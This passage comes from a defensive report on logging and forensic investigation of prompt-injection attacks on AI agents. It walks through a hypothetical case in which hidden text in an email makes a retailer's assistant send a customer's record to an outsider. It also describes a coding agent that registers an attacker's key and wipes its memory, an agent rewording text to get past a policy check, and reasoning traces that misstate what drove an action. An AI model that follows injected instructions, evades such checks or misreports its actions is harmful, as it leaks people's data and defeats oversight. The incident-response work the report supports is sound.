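| System prompt version | Which standing instructions did the operator give the model? | No | Text is opt-in; no version field |
| Full input | What did the model read? | Yes | Opt-in |
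| Raw output | What did the model write or ask for? | Yes | Opt-in |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and with what settings? | Version only | On by default, where available |
| Retrieved documents and their versions | What did the application look up, and what did it say then? | Documents, but no version | Opt-in; identifier and relevance score, but no version |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier session influence this one? | No | No field |
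| Tool calls, arguments and results | What did the assistant do, and what came back? | Yes | Names on by default; arguments and results opt-in |
| Detector scores | What did the detector flag, and how strongly? | No | No field |
| Approvals | Who allowed the action, and what did they see? | No | No field |
| Trace identifier | Which records belong to the same task? | Yes | On by default |

Elsewhere in its framework, CoSAI does recommend tracking system prompt versions. The "confidence score" in its list is the model's confidence in its own output, not a detector's score.

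OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. This is reasonable for engineers who want to know why an application is slow, but it makes an attack hard to investigate. With the default settings, the retailer would get little more than the tools' names and the number of tokens the model had used. Developers can also wrongly assume that they are recording the content. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of code starts recording calls to OpenAI's models, but developers have to turn on the text of prompts and answers separately.

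The conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now refers readers to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, describes the version there as still in development, with content capture still opt-in. An operator should therefore record which version of the conventions its logs follow.

The fields missing from both lists matter most for agents. An injected email could tell the assistant on Monday to remember an instruction and act on it on Thursday, and Thursday's log alone would not show why the assistant misbehaved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, recommends logging every read and write of an agent's memory. For outside data, the paper accepts a version number in place of the text, but it calls for a full copy if no versions exist or the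 agent can change the data itself.

They also want the log to show which identity the agent used for each tool call. An agent may act with a user's permissions or with its own, which can be much broader. The retailer's assistant used its own permissions when it opened a customer's record for a stranger, so the log must include both the assistant's identity and the sender's address.

The log should also record the events that led to an approval. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the approved email, investigators can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check. The log should keep the exact request that the approver saw as well.

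A blank field may mean either that nothing happened or that nothing was recorded, so the software should write an explicit entry such as "no approval required" or "memory read, nothing found".

The model's reasons for choosing a tool are harder to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to keep reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. These traces can help, but they may not reflect what led to the model's action. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that it ignored the white text, but the tool log shows that it searched for the name in that text, the analyst should believe the tool log.

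### A trace of the stolen record

A trace of the retailer's theft could contain eight steps, all with the same trace identifier.

| Time | What the record shows | What the analyst would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The assistant reads the email; the log keeps its full text, sender and message identifier | Where the instruction came from |
| 02:10:01 | The detector flags the white text with a score of 0.97 | Why the alert fired |
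| 02:10:05 | The model's raw output requests two searches, one for a name that appears only in the white text | That the model followed the instruction |
| 02:10:08 | The database tool runs both searches and returns two customers' records | That the assistant obtained the data |
| 02:10:14 | The model's raw output requests two emails, one of them containing the other customer's record | What the model intended to send |
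| 02:10:17 | The email tool sends a reply about the parcel | That the sender's own question got a normal answer |
| 02:10:20 | The email tool sends the record to the outside address; no approval required | That the request became an action |
| 02:10:21 | The outside mail server accepts the message | That the data left the company |

The analyst could do without some of these details. If the email tool's log lacked the address and text, the model's raw output from six seconds earlier would still contain both. But only the last record shows that the outside server accepted the message. Without it, the analyst would have to mark the case as undetermined, because the server might have rejected the email.

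Timestamps alone can't reliably order records from separate systems, because the systems' clocks may disagree. If the mail server's clock were 30 seconds slow, the server would record the delivery at 02:09:51, before the assistant had read the email. Each record should therefore identify the step that led to it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a tool call to the session, the step in the agent's plan, the permission the agent used and the version of the policy that allowed the call.

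A mail server's records won't normally include the assistant's trace identifier. The email tool can link its own records to the server's by logging the message identifier, which appears in both. Where several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent.

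### Why running the prompt again is not enough

A saved output is more reliable than sending the same email through the assistant again, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Some providers let developers set a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry this only makes the same result more likely.

If a model follows a particular injection 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten replays of the attack will all fail. Ten failed replays are therefore weak evidence that the original attack failed. A successful replay shows that the model can follow the injected instruction, but not that it did so in the original incident.

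The system may also have changed since the attack. A provider can update the model behind a name, which is why OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered (in its examples, "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"). Someone may have edited a document that the assistant retrieved, and the assistant's memory may contain entries added since the attack. If responders have removed the hostile email, as they should, the replay may lack the text that caused the theft.

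Replays are more useful for testing a repair. Developers can feed the saved inputs and tool results to the corrected assistant many times and count how often it still follows the instruction. They first need to replace the real tools with imitations, or the replay could send the customer's record to the attacker again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Researchers split the diagnosis into four logged stages, which let them find the failed stage and restart from there with a fix.

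### Tracing an attack back to its source

In the retailer's case, an analyst can connect the email to the theft by searching for the name and address in the white text, but this kind of search doesn't always work. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to download software and upload it elsewhere. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its own memory. Between these steps, the agent carries on with the user's task. The command to clear the memory takes no arguments, so it shares no text with the web page or the key. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory could miss the key, and the attacker would still have access.

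AgentTracer is a program that works backwards from a suspicious tool call. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each call to the information that prompted it, and compares the calls with what the user asked for. Yao and colleagues tested it on logs of successful injections from two benchmarks, mixed with five months of ordinary logs containing 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94% of cases, it found the exact log line where the hostile text had entered. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it again found the line in 94% of cases, while two general-purpose agents that read the raw logs found it in 70% and 69% and recovered less than half of the attack's steps.

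In another test, the researchers linked tool calls only by time order. The share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack steps recovered from 90% to 59%. This suggests reasoning records are worth keeping even though they are unreliable. But AgentTracer had a large advantage over a real analyst, because the researchers started every test from a tool call they had already identified as part of an attack.

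There is much less public evidence from live applications. Pustozerova and colleagues note that research on attacks against AI has documented relatively few operational incidents. They list known vulnerabilities in products, such as EchoLeak and flaws in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio. A vulnerability notice shows that an attack can work, but usually doesn't describe what an operator found in its logs after someone tried it. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of an attack from logs, but that attack was a server intrusion, not a prompt injection. The argument for most fields in the first table therefore rests on benchmarks, invented cases and experience with ordinary security investigations.

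*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. An operator can test its own logs by giving an analyst the records of a planted attack and asking what happened. If the analyst has to ask the developers, the logs are probably missing a field.

### Recording inside the application or at its edges

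Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting these records. Developers can add logging code inside the application to record retrieved documents, memory and the agent's plan. Or they can intercept traffic at a boundary, such as the connection between the agent and its tools. Interception doesn't depend on every developer remembering to add logging code, but it captures only what crosses the boundary.

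Most operators will need both ready-made and manual logging. Ready-made logging code may cover the model calls but miss a tool that the retailer's developers wrote themselves. OpenTelemetry tells developers to add logging by hand for any tool calls that the ready-made code doesn't cover. For the retailer, the most important tool to log this way is the function that sends email.

Intercepting tool calls needn't slow an application noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each call before it runs and records its arguments, its output and the decision to allow or block it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a typical model response takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

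### Amazon Bedrock and AWS's method

Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers rent models, can log the calls between an application and a model. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log can include the full request and response, the time, the model, the number of tokens and the identity that made the call. Logging is off by default and covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint (a network address for requests). The same kinds of request through another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, do not appear in this log.

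If the retailer ran its assistant on Bedrock, each entry in Bedrock's log would probably identify the assistant, not the sender. The only field the retailer can fill in itself is an optional set of labels called request metadata. It should put the trace identifier there, because otherwise an analyst would have to match Bedrock's entries to the tool log by time.

Bedrock includes text of up to 100 KB in a log entry and stores anything larger as a separate file in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage. An operator that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's log service, also has to name an S3 location for these files. Otherwise the log can't hold the longest prompts, which are likely to come from agents that have read many documents.

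The invocation log records which tool calls the model requested but not whether they ran, so the retailer also needs the tool log and the mail server's records.

AWS's investigation method groups such sources under seven headings. Investigators first check whether an intruder has or had access to the account. They look for changes to the supporting infrastructure, to the AI components (such as a deleted guardrail) and to the data stores that the application searches. Under "invocation", they read the prompts and answers. They then check whether anyone reached private data and, finally, what the application had the power to do, which AWS calls "agency".

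In the retailer's case, the checks for intruders and unauthorised changes would probably find nothing, since the attacker only sent an email. That result is useful because a changed system prompt or a stolen password would call for a different response. The invocation, private data and agency checks would find the theft. AWS warns that when an AI application calls another service, the source address and software name in the log belong to the AI service.

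AWS illustrates the method with an invented case in which an intruder finds a company's credentials in a public code repository, deletes the guardrails and uses the company's models. CloudTrail showed the calls and the deletion of the guardrails, but investigators could not recover the prompts or the answers because the company had never turned on invocation logging. Turning it on after the attack would have captured only later calls.

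### How much there is to store

A chatbot's logs are cheap to store, but an agent's can be much larger. If a chatbot exchange takes up 8 KB, a million exchanges a day produce 8 GB. If an agent task produces 2 MB, a million tasks a day produce 2 TB, or about 60 TB a month.

Much of this is repetition, because an agent typically sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *d* kilobytes, the prompts add up to

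*d* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

If each step of a 50-step task adds 1.6 KB to the prompt, logging every prompt in full takes about 2 MB, although the task contains only 80 KB of distinct text. The operator could store each piece of text once and record which pieces went into each prompt. A million tasks a day would then need about 80 GB of storage a day plus the references, roughly a twenty-fifth of what full prompts would take. The record has to list the pieces for every prompt because some agents shorten or summarise their history, so an early email may no longer have been in the prompt when the model acted.

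*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise recommends keeping identifiers, labels, pointers and hashes in the main log. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Investigators can use it to check that a copy of the hostile email is genuine, but they can't recover the email from it, so the full text must also be stored somewhere. The pointer should lead to a fixed copy, because a link to a live document will show its latest version. For production applications with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting references in the log. Its April 2026 conventions did not yet define a common way to write those references.

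Sampling saves space by discarding whole traces. If the retailer kept traces for a random 1% of its tasks, it would store 20 GB a day instead of 2 TB, but it would have only a 1% chance of keeping the trace of any particular theft. A better rule is to keep every trace with an alert and every trace in which the assistant opened another customer's record or emailed a new address. At 2 MB each, the traces for the retailer's 1,090 daily alerts would take up about 2.2 GB. A random sample of the remaining traces would still help find attacks nobody had thought to look for.

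The software can apply this rule only if it holds each trace until the task ends. When a tool call starts, logging software that follows OpenTelemetry may have little information beyond the fact that a tool is about to run, so a decision made then can't depend on what the tool returns. Even the end of the task can be too early to decide. An email might plant an instruction in the assistant's memory on Monday without triggering an alert, and the resulting theft might not happen until Thursday. The operator should therefore keep every memory write with the text that caused it, even if it discards the rest of the trace.

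Truncation keeps every trace but cuts long texts short. Attackers can exploit this by putting their instructions near the end of a document. If the retailer logged only the first 1,000 characters of each email, a long complaint about a late parcel could fill that space, and the white text below the signature would be missing from the log. The software should at least record the original length and mark the cut, so that the analyst knows part of the email is missing.

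## How long should logs be kept, and who may read them?

Privacy is usually a harder problem than storage cost when an operator decides how long to keep its logs. At 80 GB a day, six months of the retailer's traces would fit in about 15 TB. But nearly all of its million daily interactions come from people who aren't attackers, and their emails include names, home addresses and sometimes details of an illness or debt. An investigator would like to keep everything for years, because nobody knows in advance which session will matter. Under privacy law, the retailer should keep little and delete it soon, and most customers want the same.

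Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* acknowledges that protecting privacy can make incidents harder to investigate. AI systems tend to have minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs by default, and "those same defaults narrow the forensic record" when someone has to establish what a user saw or what data the model accessed. The document says operators must compromise on both privacy and investigation, and advises them to agree on the compromise and document it before an incident.

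### What model providers keep

Model providers often keep their own copy of prompts and answers, mainly to catch customers who misuse the model. OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a similar limit for ordinary API traffic but a much longer one for flagged content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets separate rules for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

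Google's retention periods depend on how the customer buys access. Google's *Additional usage policies* applies to the Gemini API, while Google Cloud has its own rules and exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from some of them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets retention periods by model. The table covers only storage for abuse monitoring, since features that save files or conversations have their own periods.

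| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Same, or longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | 30 days by default | Longer |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, newer OpenAI models and Claude Fable and Mythos | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
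| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Not kept | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with possible review by AWS staff |

Microsoft's documentation for Azure doesn't give a retention period in days. In a thread on Microsoft's forum, *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (Lesson, 2026), a moderator said that Azure keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days.

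The operator can't use this copy as a backup, so it has to keep its own records if it wants to investigate attacks on its application. The same moderator wrote that customers have no access to the copy, and AWS's *Data retention* warns that Bedrock may keep data for safety review and that customers can't retrieve this data.

### Zero-retention agreements

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store the prompt or the answer after returning the answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. OpenAI still keeps images that a scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and features such as stored conversations and files save data even for customers with zero retention. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

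Customers may have to take steps themselves to get zero data retention. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* requires separate actions in several areas. For Azure, one moderator in Lesson's thread said that no public zero-retention plan existed, but another said that customers could get the same result through modified abuse monitoring, the opt-out from human review. An approved customer can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking the "ContentLogging" setting, which Microsoft says appears with the value "false" only in that case.

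With zero retention, the provider has few records that could help an investigator. OpenAI's *Admin and audit logs API for the API Platform* explains that administrative logs, which record changes to users, keys and settings, continue as before. These would help if an intruder had created a new key, but not in the retailer's case.

However, the agreement binds only the provider. The retailer can still keep full traces on its own servers, and has more reason to, because nobody else will have a copy.

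Zero retention also makes some attacks harder for the provider to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Software can't recognise the series if it checks each request separately and keeps no record. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30-day retention by default for Fable and Mythos, even for customers who had zero retention for earlier models.

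OpenAI took a different approach, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. In the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later announced a similar option, which keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account and sends the flags to the customer. Until this option is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, but on Bedrock this interim arrangement ends on 31 December 2026.

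Both systems leave it to the customer's staff to read the flagged conversations. This suits a bank that is not allowed to show its files to outsiders. It works less well when the customer is the suspect, because the provider depends on the suspect to hand over the evidence.

### An attack found on day 45

Suppose the retailer's detector had missed the white text, and the retailer deletes its traces after 30 days. On day 45, the customer whose record was stolen reports a phone call from a stranger who knew their order history.

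The trace of the theft is gone, and a copy at OpenAI or Anthropic would normally be gone too, unless Anthropic's classifiers had flagged the request. Google would keep the Gemini API's copy for another ten days, but it says it uses these logs only to enforce its own policies.

The retailer has to rely on whatever its other systems kept. If the mail server stores messages for a year, a search for the customer's name will find the outgoing email and the outside address it was sent to. The hostile email may also still be in the support inbox. The two emails make an injection very likely, although no record shows the model's request that connected them. Searching for the outside address would also reveal other successful thefts by the same attacker. If a support employee had deleted the hostile email, the retailer could prove the leak but not its cause.

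The first step on day 45 is to suspend automatic deletion. The oldest surviving trace is from day 15, and the system deletes another day of traces each night. If the attacker kept sending emails until day 20, the traces from days 15 to 20 would show how the attack works. If a manager takes five days to approve the suspension, the system will delete almost all of those traces in the meantime.

Missing logs can also increase the number of people the retailer has to warn. If the database log has expired too, the retailer can't show whose records the assistant didn't access.

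Companies whose employees use ChatGPT at work can run into the same limit. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days and can't recover deleted data, so it tells customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously.

An operator can base its storage period on how long earlier attacks went unnoticed. If 95% of them were discovered within 80 days, keeping traces for 90 days would cover those cases and leave time to suspend deletion. But past cases will probably understate the delay, because an operator that deletes everything after 30 days will struggle to confirm attacks it hears about later, and those attacks may never enter its statistics.

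### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum storage period for logs, but only for high-risk systems. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the resulting logs, and *Article 26*, also on the Commission's website, requires the same of deployers. A provider is a company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. An operator can be both.

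Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can override this, particularly data protection law. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 requires logging events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It doesn't specifically require logging the full text of prompts and answers. An operator might therefore keep all the logs the Act requires, for six months, and still be unable to reconstruct an injection.

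These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amendment adopted that July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. If the retailer used software to rank job applicants, that software would probably be high-risk, unlike the parcel assistant.

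The GDPR already applies, including to a parcel assistant that serves customers in the EU. It does not set a retention period in days. Its data-minimisation principle allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage-limitation principle allows the organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

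The GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, so an operator can log personal data to investigate attacks. But the operator has to justify how much it logs and how long it keeps the logs. A record of how long earlier attacks went unnoticed is a much better justification than the chance that the data might be needed one day. People can ask the operator to erase their data, although the operator may keep what it needs for legal claims.

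datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for storage schedules. That gives operators of high-risk systems a clear reason to keep the logs that the Act requires. It is a weaker reason to keep the full text of every conversation for as long.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can order an operator to keep logs longer than it had planned. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that users' deletions would destroy evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

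The order covered ordinary API traffic and conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. The company objected on privacy grounds, but district judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

In October 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute in the same case, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

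For four months, a legal order prevented OpenAI from fully keeping its promise to delete conversations. An operator that tells users "we delete your messages after 30 days" should therefore add an exception for legal orders. It should also assume that an opponent in court may read whatever it stores.

### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Redaction removes names, card numbers and similar details before the software stores a trace. This reduces the harm from a leak, but redaction software misses some personal details and can remove evidence. The best clue in the retailer's case was the outside email address, which most redaction tools would delete with all the other email addresses.

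Pseudonyms let an analyst see that three hostile emails named the same recipient without knowing who it is. The software replaces each email address with a code and always uses the same code for the same address. A separate, better-protected system holds the key that links codes to addresses. The code shouldn't be a plain hash of the address, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for matches. Pseudonyms give little protection in free text, where a customer who describes their job, street and illness is easy to recognise without a name. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remain personal data for an operator that can reverse the codes.

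Another approach is to store content and metadata separately and delete the content sooner. On day 45, the metadata could still show that the assistant read an email, opened two customers' records and sent a message to an unfamiliar address. It wouldn't show the white text, but the analyst would know which session to examine and which customer to warn. Anthropic similarly keeps classifier scores for years after it deletes the flagged text.

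Keeping only flagged sessions for longer saves the most space, but it fails in the day-45 case because the detector missed that attack. It also exposes many innocent people. If the retailer kept its 1,090 daily alerts for two years, it would hold about 730,000 harmless conversations and about 66,000 attacks. Once a reviewer marks an alert as false, the session should go back to the ordinary storage period.

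The retailer could combine these methods in a schedule like this one. The periods are only examples, and its lawyers would have to check them.

| Record | Storage period | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of ordinary sessions and false alerts | 90 days | Analysts with an open alert or an approved search |
| Metadata with pseudonyms | 1 year | The SOC |
| Full traces of confirmed attacks | Until the case and any legal claims end | The assigned investigators and lawyers |
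| Record of who read the logs | 2 years | Someone outside the SOC |

### Rules for reading the logs

Microsoft's limits on its abuse reviewers are a useful model for operators. The retailer's analysts could open the session behind an alert without approval, since they need it immediately. A search across all customers' conversations should require a stated reason and a second person's approval. At night, the analyst on duty could search first and explain the next morning.

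The same rules should cover developers, outside vendors and any AI system that triages alerts. Developers often have the widest access because they use the logs to fix ordinary faults, but they seldom need customers' names to do that.

The system should also record each time someone reads the logs, in a place that the reader can't edit. Anthropic says it does this when its staff read conversations stored under the 30-day rule, and that only a small group of approved reviewers may read them. Such a record can expose an employee who looks up a neighbour's complaints, but only after the employee has read them and only if someone examines the record. It also can't stop an authorised analyst from copying what is on the screen.

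Operators can enforce some of these choices through software. A Bedrock customer can set a company-wide policy that stops teams from letting AWS store prompts or letting its staff read them. Models that require storage or human review then return an error, so a developer can't accept those terms on their own to try a new model.

### Logs as a target

A log of full conversations gathers secrets in one place, where an attacker could steal them all at once instead of one at a time. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was open to anyone on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. The researchers didn't establish whether anyone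 else had found it first.

According to Wiz, the exposure gave full control of the database, so an intruder might have been able to change or delete log entries as well as read them. That would have made any later investigation unreliable.

Encryption and strict access rules make logs harder to steal, and short storage periods limit how much a thief can get. However, investigators can't use these measures to determine whether someone has altered the surviving records.

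### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. Some cloud services offer a mode in which even an administrator can't shorten that period. The retailer should put this storage in a separate account, so that an attacker who takes over the assistant can't also control its logs.

A hash chain makes changes visible. If *r*ₙ is the text of record number *n* and *H* is a hash function, the software calculates

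*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

and stores the result with the record. Each hash therefore depends on the record and on the hash before it. Suppose an attacker edits the entry for 02:10:20 to hide the address that received the stolen record. The edited text no longer matches its hash. If the attacker recalculates that hash, the entry for 02:10:21 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

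An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the chain would still appear valid. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The operator can detect both by copying the latest hash to another organisation or a separate account, for example every ten minutes. An attacker can then alter or delete only the entries added since the last copy without being caught.

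One way to reconcile permanent records with the duty to delete personal data is to store the conversations separately and put only their hashes in the chain. The operator can then delete a conversation on schedule without breaking the chain. The operator should also mix a random value into each hash and delete that value with the text, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it.

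A valid chain, checked against outside copies, shows that nobody changed the covered records after the software wrote them. It can't prove that the records were true when written. An attacker who controls the assistant can make it write "no email sent" after sending one, and the chain will still be valid. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.
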